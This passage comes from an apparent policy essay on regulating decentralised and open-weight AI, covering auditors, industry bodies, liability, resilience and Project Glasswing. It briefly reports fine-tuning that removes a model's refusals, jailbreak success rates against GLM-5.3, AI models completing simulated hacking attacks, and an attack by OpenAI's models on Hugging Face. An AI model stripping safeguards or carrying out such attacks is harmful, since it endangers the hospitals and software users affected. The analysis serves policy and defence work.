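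Tax authorities rely on this method, and their experience suggests that agencies should collect routine information from third parties rather than from the people they supervise. The US tax agency audits well under 1% of individual returns. It estimates that Americans fail to report only about 1% of their wages, which employers also report, but more than half of the income that nobody else reports. For AI, hosts and model-sharing sites are the equivalent of employers, and can tell an agency which derivatives are popular. Popularity is a reasonable guide to harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but a poor guide to the risk of a model helping someone make a pathogen, because a model with very few downloads could be more dangerous than a popular one.

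An agency also needs to hear about problems it didn't look for. American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report near misses to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system has collected around two million reports. They are useful for finding hazards, but they can't be used to measure how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report.

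AI law relies mostly on developers' own reports, which miss a lot once weights are published. The AI Office also has channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Channels for hosts and victims would also be useful. Hugging Face, for example, had detailed records of the July attack by OpenAI's models.

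### Auditors

Accredited auditors can add to an agency's capacity because the developer pays them. The agency sets the qualifications, the auditor examines the developer, and the agency checks some of the auditor's work. In December the Long-Term Stock Exchange, an American exchange, proposed standards that would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI safeguards and public reports on their risk policies, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

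Auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Under this system, a suspicious number of readings fell just under the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited polluted less.

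An AI regulator could copy all three changes. It would still need enough auditors, and Christoph notes that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's staff. A model's ability to help a hacker is also harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so repeating the auditors' measurements would cost more.

### An industry body with a public supervisor

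The most ambitious proposal of 2026 would give much of the supervision to the industry. On 14 July Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop that plan.

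FINRA is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and in practice most must belong to it. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves the rules and hears appeals. In Hassabis's version, independent technical experts would review AI models and the industry would pay for their salaries and compute, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

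Thomas, who had proposed such a body in April, describes how it would work. Any company with a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP or more would have to join. The body would have two or three more independent governors than industry ones. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, including internal deployment. A levy on compute providers would fund the body. A 0.1% charge on $100 billion of compute spending would raise $100 million, as much as Obernolte wants for CAISI. The levy would also collect money from people who run foreign and open-weight models on American hardware.

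The main argument for this design is practical. Congress could let an ordinary agency pay engineers $1 million a year and skip the usual rulemaking delays, but Thomas points out that it has only ever given such freedoms to industry bodies, and has done so repeatedly. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces an abstract that likewise finds existing government systems unsuited to detecting the risks or judging the laboratories' safeguards. The constitutional difficulty is that private bodies may not make binding rules alone, so a public agency would have to approve each one. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) described the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate in this way, but Thomas cites the electricity grid, where a different agency supervises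 an industry body.

Self-regulatory bodies have a mixed record in finance. In the early 1990s, two economists noticed from public price data that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange almost never quoted certain prices, which kept their profit margins wide. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, to which the dealers belonged, had failed to police them. According to the Cato Institute (2026), Congress had already expanded the SEC's authority in 1975 after earlier gaps in self-regulation, and power moved gradually from the private body to the government. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but says they should not replace public oversight. Critics on the right have called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state", though Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds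 odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary rulemaking.

For decentralised development, the main weakness is that a membership threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would bring in only a handful of companies, which are the easiest for a government to supervise anyway. Thomas leaves open-weight models to the public supervisor, which would test them at public expense and keep a register of the models that hosts and other businesses may deploy. Deployers would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned a model to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous capabilities. Cursor might have found it hard to declare this about Composer 2, since training a model to write better software may also make it better at attacking software.

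### Insurance and liability

Insurers have a reason to inspect because their own money is at stake. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring boilers in Connecticut in 1866, when boiler explosions were common. Its engineers examined each boiler and could demand repairs before the company covered it. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, although better steel and legal safety codes also contributed.

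Boilers usually explode one at a time, but models derived from the same base can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. The average cost is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total will almost never exceed $20 million. But suppose all 1,000 firms use derivatives of one model, and there is a 1% chance a year that a single flaw causes a claim at every firm. The average cost is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year in 100. To cover these shared failures, an insurer must hold far more capital, or it must refuse to cover them.

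Liability can lead firms to police themselves even without an inspector. Imagine that a release has a 5% chance of causing $50 million of damage, and that $1 million of testing would cut the chance to 1%. Testing saves

4% × $50 million = $2 million

in expected damage, so a firm that would have to pay for all of it will test. A firm with only $5 million to lose saves just $200,000 by testing, so it has no financial reason to do it. A volunteer with no assets saves almost nothing.

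Liability can even encourage development to spread across more companies. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that efforts to avoid liability for workplace hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Large companies could leave dangerous work to small ones with few assets to lose. An AI company facing strict liability might similarly let a small partner release its riskiest models. Compulsory insurance would prevent this, because the small firm would have to find an insurer willing to cover it.

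European lawmakers have not settled how far AI liability should go. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability to the AI Act. In the United States, President Trump asked leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing", but ABC News reports that his administration hasn't said how it will monitor them.

### Developers who are abroad, penniless or hard to identify

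All these methods become harder to use when the developer is not a local company with money.

| Method | Developer abroad | Developer with no revenue | Loose group of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Local hosts can require it | Works if it is free and quick | One member must sign for the rest |
| Sampling | Agency can test published weights without permission | Same, but the developer may be unable to pay for repairs | Agency may find nobody to send the results to |
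| Incident reports | Local hosts and victims can report | A free reporting service helps, but fines do not | Users are more likely to report than members |
| Auditors | Governments must accept each other's auditors | Somebody else must pay | Auditor can test the model, but there may be no company procedures to examine |
| Industry body | Rules can bind local hosts | Fees must depend on size | Group may have no legal existence, so it cannot join |
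| Insurance | Local firms that use the model can buy cover | Premium is unaffordable | Nobody to hold the policy |
| Liability | Court needs assets it can seize | A judgment is worth little | Claimant must find each member |

Decentralisation weakens supervision least when regulators test a sample of models, because anyone can test published weights. A regulator may therefore learn more about a foreign open-weight model than about a domestic closed one, but have less power to change the foreign model.

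### One harmful model and four contributors

In a hypothetical case, a company in China publishes a model with 30 billion weights, trained to refuse requests for help with hacking. A student in Brazil finds that it also refuses harmless programming questions, trains the refusals away and publishes the result. A teacher in Germany publishes a collection of software exploits for a security course. A hobbyist in Canada trains the student's version on the teacher's collection, compresses it to fit on a laptop and uploads it. A gang then uses it to hack a hospital in Spain.

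European law would probably not treat the student or the hobbyist as a new provider, because the Commission's test sets the limit at a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens, it used 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts the limit at 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Training on 100 million tokens, the student would use one fifty-thousandth of that limit, and the hobbyist, training on 500 million, would use one ten-thousandth. The company remains the provider of the original, but nobody has a duty to assess the modified version that did the damage.

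Nor is it obvious who made the model dangerous. Suppose the original can complete 30% of a set of hacking tasks but accepts only 5% of such requests, and the hobbyist's training raises its ability to 55%. Multiplying ability by willingness gives a rough measure of the help a criminal can get:

| Version | Help available |
|---|---|
| Original | 30% × 5% = 1.5% |
| Original with exploit training only | 55% × 5% = 2.75% |
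| Student's version | 30% × 100% = 30% |
| Hobbyist's version | 55% × 100% = 55% |

Exploit training adds 25 points to the student's model but only 1.25 points to the original, so the hobbyist did serious harm only because the student had gone first. The Shapley value, a method from economics that averages each change's effect over both possible orders, assigns about 40 points to removing the refusals and 13 to the exploit training. But it doesn't account for what each developer intended or knew. The student wanted a better programming assistant, while the hobbyist knew that the training data consisted of attacks, and a court would care about that knowledge.

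The hospital could sue the gang if someone identified it. The EU's revised product liability law, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software. But only individuals can claim compensation under it, and it excludes free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The German authorities can question the teacher, whose collection may be lawful. Spanish investigators need help from Canada and Brazil to reach the other two individuals. Hugging Face could remove both derivatives in an afternoon and find related ones if their uploaders had filled in the base-model label.

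Lawmakers could hold the original developer responsible for whatever others later do with its model. The developer has the most money, but it can't control what strangers do, and the rule would make publishing any capable model very risky. Holding each contributor responsible only for their own change would be fairer, but would require four investigations. It is probably best to hold the last publisher responsible, in this case the hobbyist, who was the only one able to test the finished model before its release. Requiring the last publisher to run a standard test and label the base model would cost little. This wouldn't deter someone who uploads anonymously, so the sharing site would also need a duty to act on warnings.

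### Regulation with more than one centre

The hospital case fits the account of regulation in *Decentring Regulation*, a 2001 article by the British legal scholar Julia Black. She argued that many organisations regulate one another, with or without the state's involvement, and rejected the picture of a state that knows what is wrong, issues commands and gets obeyed. In her account, firms understand their own operations better than officials do, and no single actor sees the whole problem. Private bodies also hold power, because they too set rules and impose penalties. Firms respond to a rule according to their own interests, so its effects are hard to predict. Governments and firms also depend on each other for things they lack.

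AI fits the description well. Nvidia was regulating foreign cloud providers in Black's sense when it told them to earn most of their revenue outside China. An agency that accepts this view will spend less time commanding developers and more time influencing the hosts, insurers, auditors and large customers that already influence those developers.

Polycentric governance is a related idea, in which several independent authorities make decisions about overlapping problems. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the term in 1961 for American cities with many separate local governments. Most reformers thought this arrangement was chaotic and wanted to merge the governments. Supporters of polycentric governance argue that separate authorities can try different rules and copy what works, and that each knows its own area. For example, a New Zealand agency is better placed than regulators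 in Brussels to judge a speech model for te reo Māori.

Another advantage is that the failure of one authority doesn't stop the rest. After the American centre stopped publishing in August, the British institute continued, and its December results on Kimi K3.1 Pro were public.

But adding more regulators doesn't help if they all leave the same gap. California's law did not cover the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, and Uuk cites a *New York Times* report that it was unclear whether the attack fell under the European Act, which generally exempts testing before release.

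Firms can also seek out lenient rules. In 2007 Countrywide, then America's largest mortgage lender, changed its legal form so that the Office of Thrift Supervision would supervise it instead of a stricter agency. The office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so it had a reason to attract them. Congress abolished it after several of those firms collapsed in the financial crisis. Developers of open-weight models can move more easily than banks. Splitting enforcement among many authorities can cause problems even within one legal system. Christoph notes that 27 national agencies enforce Europe's data protection law unevenly, and that the AI Act avoids this for general-purpose models by making the Commission responsible for enforcement.

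These arrangements also weaken accountability. A company can appeal to a court if a government refuses it a licence, but a Malaysian cloud provider that loses its supply under Nvidia's rule can only complain to Nvidia. Voters can't remove an insurer or a model-sharing site whose decisions they dislike. Black herself later wrote about how hard it is for such arrangements to earn legitimacy with everyone they affect.

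The best evidence on dividing the work between large and small agencies comes from police forces. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her students compared forces in and around American cities, and found that small ones generally patrolled neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones. Crime laboratories worked better at a larger scale, because they needed expensive equipment and specialists that a small town couldn't keep busy. Full evaluations of AI models also need expensive equipment and specialists, so a few well-funded institutes could run them and share the results, while national and sectoral agencies deal with the hospitals, banks and small developers they already know.

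## Steering through rules on use, public money and defences

A medical regulator can judge a hospital's new diagnostic software without knowing who trained the model inside it. Some researchers think governments should protect against dangerous AI mainly through this kind of regulation, and stop relying mainly on control over AI developers.

### Helen Toner's adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, responds to a common argument for keeping capable models out of most people's hands:

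1. AI is getting much better at programming and scientific research.
2. Those skills could make it easier to hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons.
3. Somebody will try.
4. Societies can't yet reliably stop such attacks, and a single one could be catastrophic.
5. Therefore governments must prevent widespread access to models with these skills.

Toner accepts the premises but thinks the conclusion is probably wrong, because a fixed level of capability takes less and less compute to reach. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors would at first monitor a few enrichment plants but eventually have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to keep a dangerous AI capability scarce indefinitely would likewise require more surveillance and become less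 effective each year.

She would use the delay instead. Her "adaptation buffer" is the time defenders have between clearly seeing a dangerous capability coming and finding it in everyone's hands:

buffer = warning before the first model has it + lag before everyone can get it.

With three months' warning and a five-month lag, defenders would have eight months. Better tests and forecasts lengthen the warning, and short delays before developers publish weights lengthen the lag. Many of the defences Toner suggests don't involve AI, such as training the staff of infrastructure companies, planning how to recover from a large cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

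This strategy requires less of developers than an indefinite ban would. The leading developers matter mainly because their newest models show what everyone else will soon be able to do, so a government could learn a lot from three companies even if it couldn't control the rest.

Some people object that guarding the frontier is enough, because whoever has the best model can defend against attackers who have older ones. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. But the best model protects a water company, for example, only if somebody uses it to fix the company's software.

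Toner accepts that her strategy might fail. Several dangers might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Her strategy also doesn't cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because societies have no experience of adapting to that.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also argue that a model often lacks the context to identify a harmful request. For example, a criminal who wants an employee's password might ask one model to summarise public profiles and another to write a friendly email. Both requests are ordinary, and only the criminal's own program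 combines the results into an attack. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training are better defences than safeguards in the model, because they work whichever model wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor think non-proliferation would also make societies more fragile. If most applications relied on a few permitted models, one flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone leaked a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one, a government that had relied on keeping models scarce would have no other protection ready.

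They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. This includes early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, more technical experts in government, and incentives for software developers to use AI to find flaws in their own software. These measures would help however AI turns out. They also favour competition and open models, but concede that both could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

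As that concession shows, people who expect superintelligence within a few years will probably reject the advice on open models, but they can accept nearly everything else. *AI is not normal technology*, for example, disputes the premise of gradual, familiar change but still finds that the policy conclusions may be correct, because a country whose adversaries are speeding up can't risk slowing its own defences.

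In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor softened their position, accepting that limits on access might help in the short run and that testing before release could give defenders time. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates AI's effect on jobs from its misuse. A company may need years to reorganise around a new technology, but an attacker can use a new model the day it appears. Slow adoption therefore gives no protection against misuse, and the danger depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

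They still require strong justification for measures that act on anticipated harm, restrict people who didn't cause it and bypass normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic had all three features.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments neglect resilience. Building it takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas one official can sign an order to an AI company. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals and 50,000 community water systems, so a government that gives up on reaching thousands of developers has to reach tens of thousands of possible victims instead. But these organisations are much easier to deal with, because they have known addresses, most of them want protection, and many already have a regulator.

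### A medical device and an anonymous attacker

Rules on the use of AI can work without any contact with the model's developer. Suppose a small American company starts from an open-weight Chinese model and builds software that checks X-rays for signs of lung cancer. Before selling it, the company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks what the software is for and whether it performs as claimed. Once the software is on sale, the company must report serious injuries and malfunctions, and the FDA can order a recall. The radiologist who signs the patient's report answers to a licensing board, and a patient harmed by a defect can sue the company.

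Authorisation is a form of steering because it sets a condition on the application's release, although it leaves the base model unchanged. It may also influence which base models manufacturers choose. A significant software change can require a new review, so manufacturers have a reason to prefer published weights, which no supplier can change. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, so this method can handle many manufacturers.

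Medical device rules work for radiology software because the seller wants to operate openly, inspectors can visit the company, and doctors can often trace a missed tumour to a product. But when someone at home asks a general chatbot about chest pain, nobody has sold a medical device and no radiologist checks the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly note that investigators can often attribute a car crash to a faulty product, while researchers still disagree about what harm social media recommendation algorithms have done.

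Now suppose a gang uses an open-weight model to attack the hospital's computers. The gang has no licence or product for a regulator to withdraw. Hacking is already a crime, and a separate offence of hacking with AI would add little unless the police could identify the attackers. If a gang expects to make $500,000 and would give up $5 million to avoid prison, the law deters it only if the chance of conviction is above 10%. At a 1% chance, even doubling the penalty wouldn't deter it.

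But regulators can still regulate the hospital. The EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals and other important organisations to manage their cybersecurity risks, and to send a first warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. A rule like this makes an attack less likely to succeed, whatever model the gang uses. However, it provides no funding, and a hospital with outdated equipment may need money more than it needs the threat of a fine.

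### Paying for the models a government wants

Grants and computing time influence small developers most. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on a billion tokens takes the equivalent of one H100 GPU running for about six days. At $2.50 an hour, that costs about $360, so $10 million would pay for nearly 28,000 such jobs. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would hardly change its plans for $10 million, which is 0.1% of that revenue.

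The economist Sabrina Howell found good evidence for this outside AI. She compared energy start-ups that narrowly won a US government research grant with others that narrowly missed one. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital, from 10% to 19%. Later grants of about $1 million had little effect. Governments that use such grants in AI should probably make many small awards to new developers.

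The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers free access to computing, data and models, some of which companies provide. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version. The pilot's first call for applications was for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so the government used free computing to influence what researchers worked on. The pilot supported hundreds of projects in its first two years, but some would have gone ahead without it, and the total doesn't show how many. Officials could find out by choosing at random between equally good applications and checking how many of the rejected projects went ahead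 anyway.

The EU plans much larger sites. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for four AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and the plan has grown since then. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, one site could match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in about 145 days. But the Commission can impose only limited conditions on these sites, because private investors are to supply much of the money and will want paying customers. It has more freedom to set conditions at its smaller AI Factories, which are built around public supercomputers and offer start-ups free computing time.

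Public supercomputers have already changed which models exist. In 2022 more than 1,000 researchers used a computing grant worth about €3 million on the French supercomputer Jean Zay to train BLOOM, an open model that covers 46 human languages. In 2025 two Swiss universities used the national supercomputer Alps to train Apertus on text in more than 1,000 languages. They published the training data and methods along with the weights, and left out websites whose owners had objected. Commercial developers had little reason to do any of this. But a government that pays for a model can't make anyone use it, and neither of these models became nearly as popular as Alibaba's Qwen.

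Governments have also funded open models directly. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, to build fully open models for scientific research.

Prizes let officials set a goal without choosing who will reach it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws automatically. It gave seven small companies up to $1 million each to enter. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The top three teams shared $8.5 million, and all the finalists agreed to publish their systems as open source, giving defenders several free tools.

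A government can also attach conditions to what it buys. In 1993 President Clinton told federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star efficiency standard. Manufacturers soon sold the same machines to everyone, because the standard was cheap to meet and the government was a huge customer. Agencies could require AI suppliers to name a product's base model and provide results from a standard safety test, which would improve products more than a ban on Chinese models does. Governments can use purchasing for other ends too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

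Free tools make such conditions easier to meet. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a program for running safety tests, so a small developer doesn't have to write its own. Tools, grants and prizes can add to what people build, but they can't stop a developer whose application fails from building a dangerous model with its own money.

### How much time Mythos Preview gave defenders

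Software security was the first large test of Toner's strategy. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious software flaws and write programs to exploit them. The company gave it to about 50 organisations, many of which maintain software that others rely on, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

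Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as serious. If the same share holds for the rest, the scan found about 3,900 serious flaws.

Fixing the flaws was much slower. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic reasonably explained that the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had not ended and that publishing details early would help attackers, but outsiders still had to take most of its figures on trust.

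On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have comparable models within six to 12 months. The first comparable model that anybody could download, GLM-5.3, arrived in about three months. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, announced it on 14 August and published the weights after two weeks of evaluation with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

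Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the Chinese model was also strong at building complete exploits, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

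Defenders therefore had a little under five months, or about 143 days. To be safe in time, they needed

days to find a flaw + days to write a patch + days for users to install it ≤ 143.

If a team took 20 days to find a flaw, the full 90 days to patch it and 60 days to get the patch to users, it would finish 27 days late. If patching took two weeks, the average Anthropic gives for a serious flaw, the team would finish seven weeks early. A government that wanted to help could therefore have done more by paying people to write and install patches than by paying for more searches.

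Most organisations did not get the head start either. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200 organisations. Many people benefit indirectly, since a fix to Firefox protects everyone who installs it, but a private company still decided who could prepare first. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that tight control over access may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and draw money away from repairing weak infrastructure.

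It is hard to say how much of the benefit came from holding the model back. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less clear evidence of a jump in the ability to find them. Sceptics it mentions point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. Some partners might have found many of the same flaws with other models if they had searched as hard.

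GLM-5.3 hasn't caused an obvious catastrophe either. Blanco cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it by 6 October. This is somewhat reassuring, but victims rarely learn which model an attacker used, and one month is a short time.

Defenders face stronger models. In AISI's December tests, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company in three of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Each success cost about $42. The simulated company had no active defenders, so a well-protected one would be harder to attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, which gives defenders until then to prepare.

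### Harms that may outrun defence

Biological weapons are the strongest objection to relying on defence. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but despite the urgency, the first fully tested vaccines didn't get emergency approval until December. That wait was more than twice as long as the five months defenders had after Mythos Preview. Every dose of a vaccine also has to be made, delivered and injected, whereas a software company can copy a patch to a million computers at almost no cost.

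Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information is only one of the things an attacker needs. Governments can also screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and control specialised equipment, and these measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. The same kinds of defence do apply, but they may have to be much better. Suppose 1,000 people want to release a pathogen, 10 of them have the skill, and screening stops 90% of those who try, so one gets through. If AI raises the number with the skill to 200, then 20 get through, and screening would have to stop 99.5% to bring the number back to one.

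Anderljung and Hazell conclude in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restricting access to some capabilities will probably become more necessary as AI improves. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to such restrictions. Toner could agree with much of this, since she supports short delays. They differ mainly over which capabilities to restrict and for how long.

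Experiments can settle part of that dispute. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks like those needed to make a virus. About 5% of those who could use language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but models have improved a lot since, so researchers would need to repeat the trial with each new generation, including open-weight models with their safeguards removed.

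Testing the defences is just as important. Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders often missed toxic proteins redesigned by AI. They warned the suppliers privately first, and the updated software caught about 97% of the most worrying designs. That figure doesn't measure the share of attackers who would be stopped, and some suppliers don't screen at all, but the case shows that defenders can sometimes fix a weakness in a biological defence before it becomes widely known.

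The most useful measure of defence against hacking would be the share of known serious flaws that users have patched by the day a comparable open-weight model appears. If that share rises with each generation of models, defence is keeping up. If it falls, or if novices using an open-weight model begin to succeed in the laboratory faster than screening improves, governments will have good reason to keep that capability out of published weights for as long as they can. This would require the Chinese government's cooperation, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.
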